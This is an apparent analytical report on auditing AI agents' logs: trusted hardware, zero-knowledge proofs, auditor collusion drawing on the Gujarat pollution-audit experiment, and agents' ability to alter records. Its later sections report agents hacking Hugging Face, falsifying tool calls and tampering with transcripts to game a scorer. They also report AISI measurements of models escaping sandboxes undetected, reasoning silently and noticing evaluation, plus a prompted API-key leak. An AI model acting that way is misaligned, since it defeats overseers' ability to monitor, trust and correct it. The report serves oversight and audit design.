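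### Running the count in protected hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter a program running there. The chip can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement about which program is running on it. This gives the auditor a reason to believe the count:

1. The auditor and the firm agree on a counting program, and each computes its hash.
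2. The firm loads the program into the protected environment.
3. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The auditor checks the signature and confirms that the hash is the agreed one.
5. The program checks the log against a checkpoint held by a witness, counts the runs and returns 37, signed with a key that never leaves the protected environment.

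The firm can no longer type in 5, and it can't give the program a log it edited after the checkpoint. The firm could also run the logging program in protected hardware. The auditor would then know that the software writing the log was the version outsiders had reviewed, not one modified to leave out certain tools. This would also help with customers who don't allow storage, because an attested program could keep a running total and delete the rest.

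A simple count needs only an ordinary processor. Operators need protected graphics processors (GPUs) if they also want to run the agent's language model in the protected environment, or have an AI model read the transcripts. Attestation is quick. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a complete attestation of a protected virtual machine with an NVIDIA H200 GPU took about 1.2 seconds.

The slowdown from running AI models under confidential computing has fallen to a few percent. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same B200 machine with protection on and off, and found a loss of about 1–3% when the software was configured well. Standard software setups lost 30–40%, mainly because they send many separate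 instructions to the GPU, each over an encrypted channel. Grouping the instructions removed most of that loss. Training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in a low figure, but they explain where each loss arises and how they measured it. They did not test whether the protection withstands an attack.

The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, this means trusting the manufacturer's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing. The H100's stated protection excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. That is a serious gap in an audit, because the operator may own the machine and have months of unsupervised access to it. It would be safer for a cloud provider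 to house the hardware.

Attestation also can't fix flaws in a program. Otsuka and colleagues note that protected hardware runs whatever code it receives as written. SWE-agent omits some tool calls from its log, and it would still omit them on protected hardware, even though the attestation would correctly confirm that SWE-agent was running.

### Proving the count without showing the log

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the private data they used. The firm would give the auditor the number 37 and a proof file, which the auditor's software could check against the log's checkpoint without receiving any entries.

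The firm first commits to the log by publishing a hash of it. It then expresses the count as a long list of equations. For run *i*, let *b*ᵢ be 1 if the run used an unapproved tool and 0 if it didn't. One equation requires the *b*ᵢ to add up to 37, and others require each *b*ᵢ to agree with the tool names in the log. Let *e*ⱼ be the error in equation *j*, which is zero if the equation holds. In simplified form, the auditor picks a random number *r*ⱼ for each of the *m* equations, and the firm shows that

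*r*₁*e*₁ + *r*₂*e*₂ + … + *r*ₘ*e*ₘ = 0

If the firm set *b*ᵢ to 0 for a run that used an unapproved tool, at least one error would not be zero. The sum could then be zero only by chance. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that picks the random numbers for this kind of check from about 2¹²⁴ values, so that chance is negligible. The firm must commit to its data before it learns the random numbers, or it could choose errors that cancel out. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the firm also mixes in random values that hide the data but don't affect the check.

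Nobody seems to have published how long such a proof would take for an agent's log, but one part of it can be roughly estimated from Sable. A proof about a log has to show that the entries match the published hash. In Sable, the main proof work for one step of the hash function BLAKE3 takes 2.8 microseconds. A million entries of 512 bytes would need about nine million steps, or 25 seconds. This leaves out the time needed to commit to the intermediate values, which Solberg hasn't measured, and to hide the data. Even if the full proof took 100 times longer, it would take about 40 minutes, which is short enough for a monthly audit.

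Researchers have mostly worked on a much larger computation, proving that a particular language model produced a given reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it, which would expose a secret switch to a cheaper model. Anthropic's system, FlashProve, handles a 400-billion-parameter model and keeps its weights hidden. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70–95 times.

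These proofs are improving quickly. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation. Sable proves all 4,096 tokens of a request to a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents.

| Method | What it ran | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware, Chrapek and colleagues | Models on H100 GPUs | 4–8% of throughput |
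| Protected hardware, Asad and Grunseid | Models on B200 GPUs | 1–3% if well configured, 30–40% on standard setups |
| Sable, Solberg | A 32-billion-parameter model | Proof takes 41–50 times as long as running the model |
| FlashProve, Song | A 400-billion-parameter model | Proof takes 71–93 times as long as the model takes to read its input |

Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a model's weights, so for now it suits audits of models whose weights are already public. Its proof for a 4,096-token request is about 135 MiB, compared with 19 MB for a FlashProve request. Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which doesn't always choose the same words as the original. Sable's version matched the original's first choice of token 86.3% of the time. An operator that wants these proofs therefore has to serve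 the whole-number version to its users.

Proofs that require less computing check less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that commits to a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a 7-billion-parameter model. But the method's proof discloses some of the model's weights. Song's design checks a random sample of the computation. With its default settings, a provider could skip just under half the work and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof would require about 6.6 times as much computing.

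With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor no longer has to trust the operator's arithmetic or a chip manufacturer, but still has to trust the people who wrote the proof software. According to Solberg, Anthropic used a proof checker to verify FlashProve's protocol, but only tested the programs that implement it. The auditor also has to trust whoever wrote the log, because proofs about the model cover what it produced and not what the harness did with it. Song says his system does not prove that tool outputs are true.

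### Three correct answers about an incomplete log

All three methods return 37, although 40 runs used an unapproved tool.

| Method | Answer | Who the auditor must trust | Cost of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved query | 37 | The operator, for the log and the answer | Mostly staff time |
| Protected hardware | 37 | The chip's manufacturer and the log's writer | About a second for attestation, plus the count |
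| Zero-knowledge proof | 37 | The proof software's authors and the log's writer | Not yet measured |

None of them made a mistake, because the log does contain 37 such runs and the three missing tool calls were never in it. An attestation or a proof may even mislead a reader who takes "proved" to mean that only 37 runs broke the rule.

An auditor can look for missing entries without reading any transcripts by comparing the log with a second writer's record. Matching the two by run number is better than comparing totals, because an omission and a false entry could cancel out in the totals.

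The result also depends on what counts as a tool. An agent with permission to run programs could write a short script that contacts an unapproved service. The log would show only the approved program runner, so all three methods would count the run as compliant.

### Auditors can leak too

In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. In one of them, in March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server. The server was supposed to require a Google login, but a bug in an app written with AI silently disabled it. An attacker prompted one of the agents to reveal its API key for public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use a lot of computing, and because the credits were free and had no spending limit.

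The second incident, in May, is more relevant to confidential logs. METR's public transcript viewer accidentally let outsiders send read-only queries to a database. By default, the queries covered only public data, but a bug also made unpublished data accessible. Someone had mistakenly included output from sensitive models in the database, which was supposed to contain nothing sensitive. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. Attackers had also probed the query service, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or obtained non-public data.

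In February, before either incident, METR (2026) described a policy with six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. According to the policy, even saying that METR doesn't have access to something can give information away.

After the incidents, METR moved its public services to a separate environment, hired a security lead and expanded its own logging. It believes no sensitive information was accessed and calls both incidents near misses. But the incidents show that operators' concerns about auditors have some basis and aren't just an excuse for secrecy, and that a query system protects data only if its restrictions work and the right data is behind them.

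An auditor can reduce the damage from a break-in by holding less data. If the firm sent it only the number 37 instead of 10,000 transcripts, a thief couldn't steal the transcripts from the auditor.

### When someone has to read the transcripts

Auditors don't need to read transcripts if a program can work out the answer from recorded fields. Besides counting unapproved tools, a program can find external emails with no matching permission, runs that exceeded a spending limit, and entries that changed after a checkpoint. With proofs like FlashProve's, an auditor can also check whether the approved model produced a reply.

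A program that compares fields can't answer questions about meaning, such as whether an agent misled a customer or why it sent a document to the press. It also finds only what somebody thought to look for. If OpenAI's agents had posted to their unsanctioned message board using approved tools, a count of unapproved tools would have missed the posts.

An AI model can answer some of these questions by reading the transcripts in protected hardware and releasing only a count of the runs it finds suspicious. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, the protection would add a few percent to the cost of reading. A cryptographic proof of the same work would cost far more. At Sable's price, proving the reading of a 50,000-token transcript in 4,096-token pieces would cost about 78 cents, or $7,800 for all 10,000 runs. Sable would first need a zero-knowledge version to keep the transcripts private.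 With either method, people would still have to check a sample of the model's work.

The firm and the auditor could agree in advance that a program will check every run, and that the auditor may read the transcripts the program flags plus a random sample of the rest. Here that might mean the 37 flagged transcripts and 300 others. The auditor would see about 3% of the transcripts, and the random sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a problem that affects 1% of the remaining runs.

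## What happens if the parties meant to check each other collude?

Reading a random sample of transcripts helps only if the auditor reports what it finds. Mail providers that keep a second record and witnesses that hold checkpoints help only if they don't side with the operator. *Collusion* here means any understanding, spoken or not, under which a party that should check another stops doing so for its own benefit. This includes bribery, but also an auditor softening a finding to keep a client, even if nobody at the company asked for it. Softened findings are probably far more common than bribes, and they are harder to prove because the auditor can call them a matter of judgement.

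### Who might collude

| Pair | Possible motive | Example from the email dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and auditor | The auditor wants more work or continued access | The auditor calls the press email a "minor exception" |
| Operator and second writer | An outside mail provider wants to keep a customer | The provider deletes its entry for the email |
| Operator and witness | The witness has incidents of its own to hide | The witness countersigns a checkpoint for a rewritten log |
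| Government and operator | A ministry uses the firm's agents, or wants the firm to succeed | The regulator accepts the firm's explanation without asking for logs |

An auditor can depend on an operator even without taking its money. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need developers' cooperation for access to future models, so they may avoid findings that would put that access at risk. Even rival AI companies, which normally have little reason to help each other cheat, might keep each other's incidents quiet if they both feared a new law. Collusion by a government is the hardest to guard against, because a government can appoint the auditor, write the rules and put pressure on any witness in its territory.

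Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade auditors from 0 to 3 by who controls them. A team that reviews its own work gets 0, and a second team in the same reporting line gets 1. A separate organisation that the operator hires and pays gets 2, which is where they place most third-party audits of algorithms today. An auditor gets 3 only if someone else appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access. In their model, they assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, an auditor paid by the operator 90%, and one appointed by a regulator 100%. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for AI auditors. The best evidence on how much it matters who appoints and pays the auditor comes from audits of factory pollution in India.

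### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. According to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. False reports persisted even though the regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their certification and no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row.

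The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random and changed four things for them over two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
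4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at factories under the old system. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of readings over the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

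About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also had lower emissions than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the drop as 28%. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

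The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It usually threatened to close factories that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut off their electricity, but rarely did so for small violations. As Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior*, an audit only produces information, and other people have to act on it.

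Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement seems to have come from the terms of the work, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The researchers tested the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also warn that, over a longer period, the people repeating the measurements might start to collude with the auditors.

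Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees statewide in 2015. It had still not introduced on-site repeat measurements by 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but changed nothing.

### What could carry over to AI

The payment terms would be the easiest part to copy. AI companies could pay into a common fund, which would pay auditors a fixed fee high enough to cover a thorough audit.

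Repeat checks could also work, and in one way they would be easier than in Gujarat, because a second team can read the same transcripts as the first, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. If the second team rechecks a random 20% of an auditor's reports, an auditor that falsifies one report has an 80% chance of escaping detection, while one that falsifies ten has only an 11% chance.

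However, many of an AI auditor's findings are hard to score. Two honest auditors can disagree about whether an agent deceived a customer, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. An accuracy bonus would suit counts, such as the number of external emails sent without permission, but for judgements it might only reward auditors for guessing what the second team will write.

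Random assignment would be the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy because there are so few qualified AI auditors. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, all certified to do the same job. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. Evaluators also specialise, so a lottery might send a biosecurity team to look for deception. Drawing lots among the organisations qualified for each topic would be more sensible, but if there are only two or three of them, a company could build close relationships with them all.

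An auditor also needs time to learn how an AI company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for clients that take time to understand. Most AI companies can decline an audit. In Gujarat the regulator could close a factory that refused one, although about 30% of the factories still submitted nothing in a given year.

### Requiring several parties to agree

An operator will find it harder to corrupt several parties than one. In a *threshold scheme*, a decision counts only if at least *k* of *n* parties agree to it. For a log, the parties might be witnesses deciding whether to countersign a checkpoint.

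Suppose a firm has rewritten its log and needs signatures from all three of its witnesses. If each is corrupt with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance that all three are corrupt is

0.1³ = 0.001

But the witnesses may have something in common, such as a cloud provider, a major donor or a government that can give them orders. If there is a 0.05 chance that a shared cause like this corrupts all three at once, the figure becomes

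0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

The firm is now about 50 times more likely to succeed. Adding witnesses hardly helps, because even with ten the chance is still 0.05. Finding witnesses with less in common helps much more. If the shared cause had a probability of 0.01, the firm's chance with three witnesses would be about 0.011.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this calculation to AI systems that audit other AI systems. It comes from reliability engineering, which uses it for backup equipment that can all fail together. If γ is the probability of a shared failure and *q* is the probability that each party otherwise fails by itself, all *k* parties fail with probability γ + (1 − γ)*q*ᵏ, which never falls below γ. Shared causes can be hard to spot in advance. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

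A rule that requires several parties to approve an action can fail without collusion if an attacker can get enough approvals through one of them. In March 2022, hackers stole 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth about a dollar, from Ronin, a cryptocurrency network built for an online game. Each withdrawal needed approval from five of Ronin's nine signers. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine. A separate organisation ran a fifth and had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the hackers got all five signatures by breaking into Sky Mavis through one employee's account. Nobody noticed the theft for six days.

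After the theft, Sky Mavis said it would require eight of nine signatures, Fortune (2022) reported. That makes theft harder, but two missing signers would block every withdrawal.

Even experts can get this trade-off wrong. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) required all three trustees to decrypt the result of its 2025 election. One trustee lost his key, which made the result unrecoverable, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). The association held the vote again from 21 November (IACR, 2025), this time letting any two trustees decrypt the result. If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key, a scheme that needs all three fails about 14% of the time, and one that needs any two fails 0.7% of the time. However, the second scheme also lets two trustees collude without the third.

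The table below shows the same trade-off for five witnesses, each corrupt with probability 0.1 and unavailable with probability 0.05. The third column adds a 0.05 chance that a shared cause corrupts all five.

| Signatures required | Enough corrupt witnesses to sign a rewritten log | The same, with a shared cause | Too few available to sign an honest log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 12.7% | 0.003% |
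| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 22.6% |

If the witnesses are independent, requiring a fourth signature makes a rewritten log almost 20 times less likely to be accepted. If their failures share a cause, the fourth signature lowers the risk only from 5.8% to 5.0%, and honest checkpoints fail much more often.

The best threshold also depends on how the operator might cheat. If *k* of *n* witnesses must sign each log, getting two conflicting logs signed takes 2*k* signatures, so at least 2*k* − *n* corrupt witnesses must sign both. Under a three-of-five rule, the operator needs one corrupt witness, and the chance that at least one of the five is corrupt is 41%. Under a four-of-five rule, the operator needs three, and the chance falls to 0.86%. Requiring four signatures is therefore safer unless auditors compare their checkpoints with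 one another.

### Remedies and their drawbacks

Thresholds work well for witnesses, who only check whether a new checkpoint is consistent with the last. Auditors use judgement and are expensive, so few audits will have five of them. Most proposals instead try to change what an auditor gains or loses by being honest.

If a regulator or an insurer appointed the auditor, companies couldn't shop around for a lenient one. Farley and Lansang (2025) argue in *AI Auditing* for compulsory audits by professional auditors under government oversight. But whoever appoints the auditor has interests too. A government may want its leading AI company to pass. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have good reason to measure risk accurately. But an insurer pays only up to the policy limit, so it has less reason to worry about a catastrophe that would cost far more.

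Pooled fees would stop an auditor's income from depending on its client's opinion. But somebody has to set the fee, and if it is too low, auditors will skip work, as they did in Gujarat. Pooling also doesn't improve access if the company still controls it. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards new payment models by the end of 2026, but they didn't recommend one because there is so little evidence about which works. Some other industries use a simpler rule that limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. To stay under 15%, an auditor whose clients all pay the same needs at least seven of them, which is difficult with so few frontier developers.

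Rotation helps stop auditors growing too close to a company's staff, and each auditor knows that a successor may look at the same records. But new teams take time to become useful, and Gujarat's three-year limit wasn't enough by itself. Congress left compulsory rotation out of its 2002 reform of financial auditing, even though three former chairmen of the SEC had testified in favour of it.

Repeat audits test the auditor's work directly, so they are probably the most useful remedy for softened findings. They cost more, and they give a second team access to confidential logs, which operators will dislike. Gujarat's failure to introduce them may mean they are hard to sustain. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain that failure.

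Whistleblowers can expose collusion that leaves no trace in the records, and Brundage and colleagues suggest protected reporting channels and cash rewards. California's law protects employees of AI developers, but an auditor's employee who saw a manager soften a finding, or an engineer at a mail provider who saw an entry disappear, would need similar protection. Rewards might encourage false accusations, though, and a whistleblower may leak confidential material along with the evidence. Protecting whistleblowers can't help if an auditor softened a finding alone and told nobody.

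Finally, the law could make auditors liable for careless or dishonest reports. But an organisation with 20 staff couldn't pay the damages from a catastrophe, and the threat of ruin might drive good evaluators away or make them hedge their findings. Brundage and colleagues would shield auditors from liability if they act in good faith and follow best practice. They also cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings. Liability deters false reports only if someone is likely to discover them, which may be why the threat of losing certification had so little effect on Gujarat's auditors.

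### How AI auditors work today

Most AI audits resemble Gujarat's old system more than its new one. The company usually chooses its evaluators, negotiates a private contract with them and can decline to renew it. Illinois requires frontier developers to have a yearly audit, but the developer still commissions it. Evaluators get some of their money from philanthropy, so they depend less on fees than Gujarat's auditors did, but they still need the companies to give them access.

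The White House accord on superintelligence commits its signatories to outside assessment but, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could apparently meet its commitment by hiring a firm that had helped design the safeguards under review.

Research on AI auditing has a similar gap. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed work on auditing how the parts of an AI system fit together and found that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. About two thirds of them were only concepts or proposals, so the review is better evidence of what researchers have planned for than of what companies do.

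Some of the people who propose rules for auditors would also profit from them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and Brundage's paper has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, a testing and certification company. More compulsory audits would mean more work for all of them. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because some of their proposals would make their own work harder, such as public registers of conflicts of interest and limits on income from a single client. But their self-interest is a good reason to give extra weight to the Gujarat experiment, whose authors were academics with no audits to sell.

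## Can the monitored AI interfere with the record?

An AI agent may be able to change the record even if the operator, the auditor and every witness are honest. An agent that runs programs may have access to the machine that stores its log, whereas a factory chimney in Gujarat can't edit its own emissions readings.

### Why an agent is an unusual subject for an audit

Suppose the firm in the email dispute lets its agent tidy up files on the server where the harness keeps its log. The agent could delete the entry for 6 March even without a bad motive, while clearing out old files. An employee with the same access could do this too, but a firm may run thousands of copies of an agent at once, far more than it could supervise individually.

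The agent also writes some of the evidence itself. Much of a transcript is *reasoning text* (often called the chain of thought), which a model writes as it works through a task. If an agent emails the press, an auditor can check the recorded email against the mail gateway, but there is no independent record of why the agent sent it.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines an AI system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Researchers agree that monitorability matters but draw different lessons from the evidence so far.

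### Agents have left plenty of traces so far

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, METR, 2026) says that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers. In recent incidents, agents left a lot of evidence in their reasoning, logs and other technical records, which made the misconduct much easier to notice.

In May 2026, Jordan Taylor of AISI gave a similar personal view. He called present oversight "pretty decent" and wrote that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things. But he warned that overseers might be "playing on easy-mode", because more capable models would be better at subverting oversight and would do work that is harder to understand.

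This evidence may understate how well agents can hide their tracks. People can investigate only the incidents they know about, so any agent that succeeded would be missing from the sample. The agents may also have left traces because they weren't trying to hide from people. In the OpenAI incident, the agents' stated reasons for tampering with transcripts were always about fooling an automated scorer. Their failure to hide from human investigators is therefore weak evidence of how well they could have hidden.

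Rein also thinks the present situation may not last. He argues that companies should treat the tools that record and display agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure. This would probably mean protecting logging software as carefully as the systems that store passwords, letting few people change it and having outsiders test it regularly. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside stress tests have already found gaps in companies' monitoring.

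### Reasoning text as evidence

Reasoning text can show intent, which a list of actions often can't. If an agent emails a confidential file to the press, the action looks the same whether the agent misread an address or meant to leak the file, but the reasoning may show which it was.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by a large group of AI researchers, calls monitoring an AI's reasoning a unique but fragile opportunity for AI safety. It says this monitoring will miss some misconduct, as every other known method does, and recommends using it alongside other methods.

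The opportunity is fragile partly because developers' choices affect how readable the reasoning is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a developer might, for example, reject a design change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. But the Forum also says other considerations may sometimes matter more than legibility. For instance, some proposed safety methods involve training the reasoning directly, which could make it less useful to a monitor.

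An agent's reasoning text, like a log it writes itself, is most convincing when it incriminates the agent, for example when the agent writes that it knows an action is forbidden and then takes it. Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence, because an agent trying to mislead a reader would write the same thing. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

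### What the AI Security Institute measured

In May 2026, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) predicted that oversight would get harder, drawing on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, governments, non-profits and universities. AISI then tracked the relevant properties while testing new models before their release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

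凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures:

| What AISI tested | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working, by how long a strong competition student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Leaving specified content out of the reasoning when told to | Less able | More able, but rarely for tens of thousands of words |
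| Attempts to leave a simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) and 32% (a model codenamed DERWENT) |

The first two results make reasoning text less reliable as evidence. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything down can also do more planning that won't appear in any log. The second result applies only to models given an explicit instruction, and AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

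The sandbox result needs several qualifications. AISI asked the models to try to escape, switched off Mythos 5.2's safeguards, and used a monitor that read only actions. The 45% figure comes from the weakest simulated sandbox and excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs (0.45 × 0.36). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

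The test also measured whether a monitor raised an alarm, which is different from whether a record survived. If a monitor misses an escape, the log may still contain the agent's actions. An auditor who reads the log later has more time, and may already know from another source that something went wrong. AISI's figures are therefore more worrying for stopping an agent than for reconstructing what it did.

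Recent models also seem to notice when someone is checking on them. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. So an auditor can't assume that logs from a test the model knows about look like logs from ordinary work.

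Developers have reported similar trends. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become significantly less monitorable. When OpenAI released Astra, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) noted that the model performed better but was better at avoiding monitoring too.

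AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It saw no sign that the trends would reverse by themselves.

METR's and AISI's findings are compatible because METR described what agents left behind in real incidents, while AISI measured what models could do when asked. An auditor can reasonably expect to find useful traces in today's logs but has less reason to rely on finding them in next year's.

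### The Hugging Face incident as a test of logs

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI didn't know at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's systems were recording the agents' activity, but nobody had recognised what the records showed.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside investigators could learn from those records afterwards. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on the datasets OpenAI gave them.

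| Record | Who held it | What it showed | What was missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | OpenAI, on an internal server | Over 70,000 messages and files from 8 to 13 July | Messages from before 6 July, and proof that nobody had altered the rest |
| Transcripts | OpenAI, in a separate logging system | Actions and reasoning from about 1,300 runs | Some activity, and exact times for individual actions |
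| Log files in the agents' own environment | OpenAI, but agents could edit them | Nothing the investigators relied on | Any assurance that they were genuine |
| Hugging Face's account of the attack | Hugging Face | Technical details, and when it cut the agents off | What the agents were thinking |

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI soon added about 200 more. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators needed to find out how much activity the transcripts left out. On their second visit, they took a random sample of messages and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. The sample included 15 messages that concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

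OpenAI then ran a simple search for runs that had contact with the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the investigators sampled 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. They traced another six to an agent or its script, but not to a specific action, and couldn't trace the last one. Since 99 of the 100 sampled messages came from agents in the dataset, the share among all messages is probably above 95%. Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of message-board activity.

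This worked because OpenAI had two records written by different software. But the test provides little evidence about agents that only read the board or communicated elsewhere. OpenAI also held both records, although Hugging Face's account gave an outside check on one important point. Its date for shutting the agents out, 13 July, matched the transcripts.

From this evidence, the investigators established that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board had joined the attack. They could also show the motive, which for most agents in a sample of 100 was to learn how the scorer worked. Agents often stated openly in their reasoning text that the attack was outside their task. The investigators searched for agents planning to falsify their own reasoning and found none. They aren't sure why agents that wanted to tamper with the record of their actions didn't plan to do the same with their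 reasoning.

Readers of the public report can check only part of this. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others.

Several things remained unknown:

- **Events before 6 July.** OpenAI moved to a fresh server that day during a security investigation, which erased the earlier messages. The investigators saw one transcript from before then and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps.
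- **Later changes to the messages.** OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, but agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them by 19 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but they can't rule it out.
- **False entries in the transcripts.** At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to find.
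- **Why many agents stopped at once.** A large share of them ended early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know the reason.

The investigation also shows the limits of logs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need complete transcripts and the ability to interview staff, search the training data for similar behaviour, and run every model involved to see whether it does the same thing again. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but their scope didn't include how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI had also deactivated the main model, which was a sensible safety measure but meant the investigators couldn't test it.

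### Write the log where the agent can't change it

The simplest protection is to send each entry to a separate machine that the agent can't access. The incident provides some evidence that this works. Agents edited the log files in their own environment, but this didn't affect the investigators' transcripts, because a different system had recorded them. The investigators found no case in which an agent changed a transcript entry after the logging system had written it.

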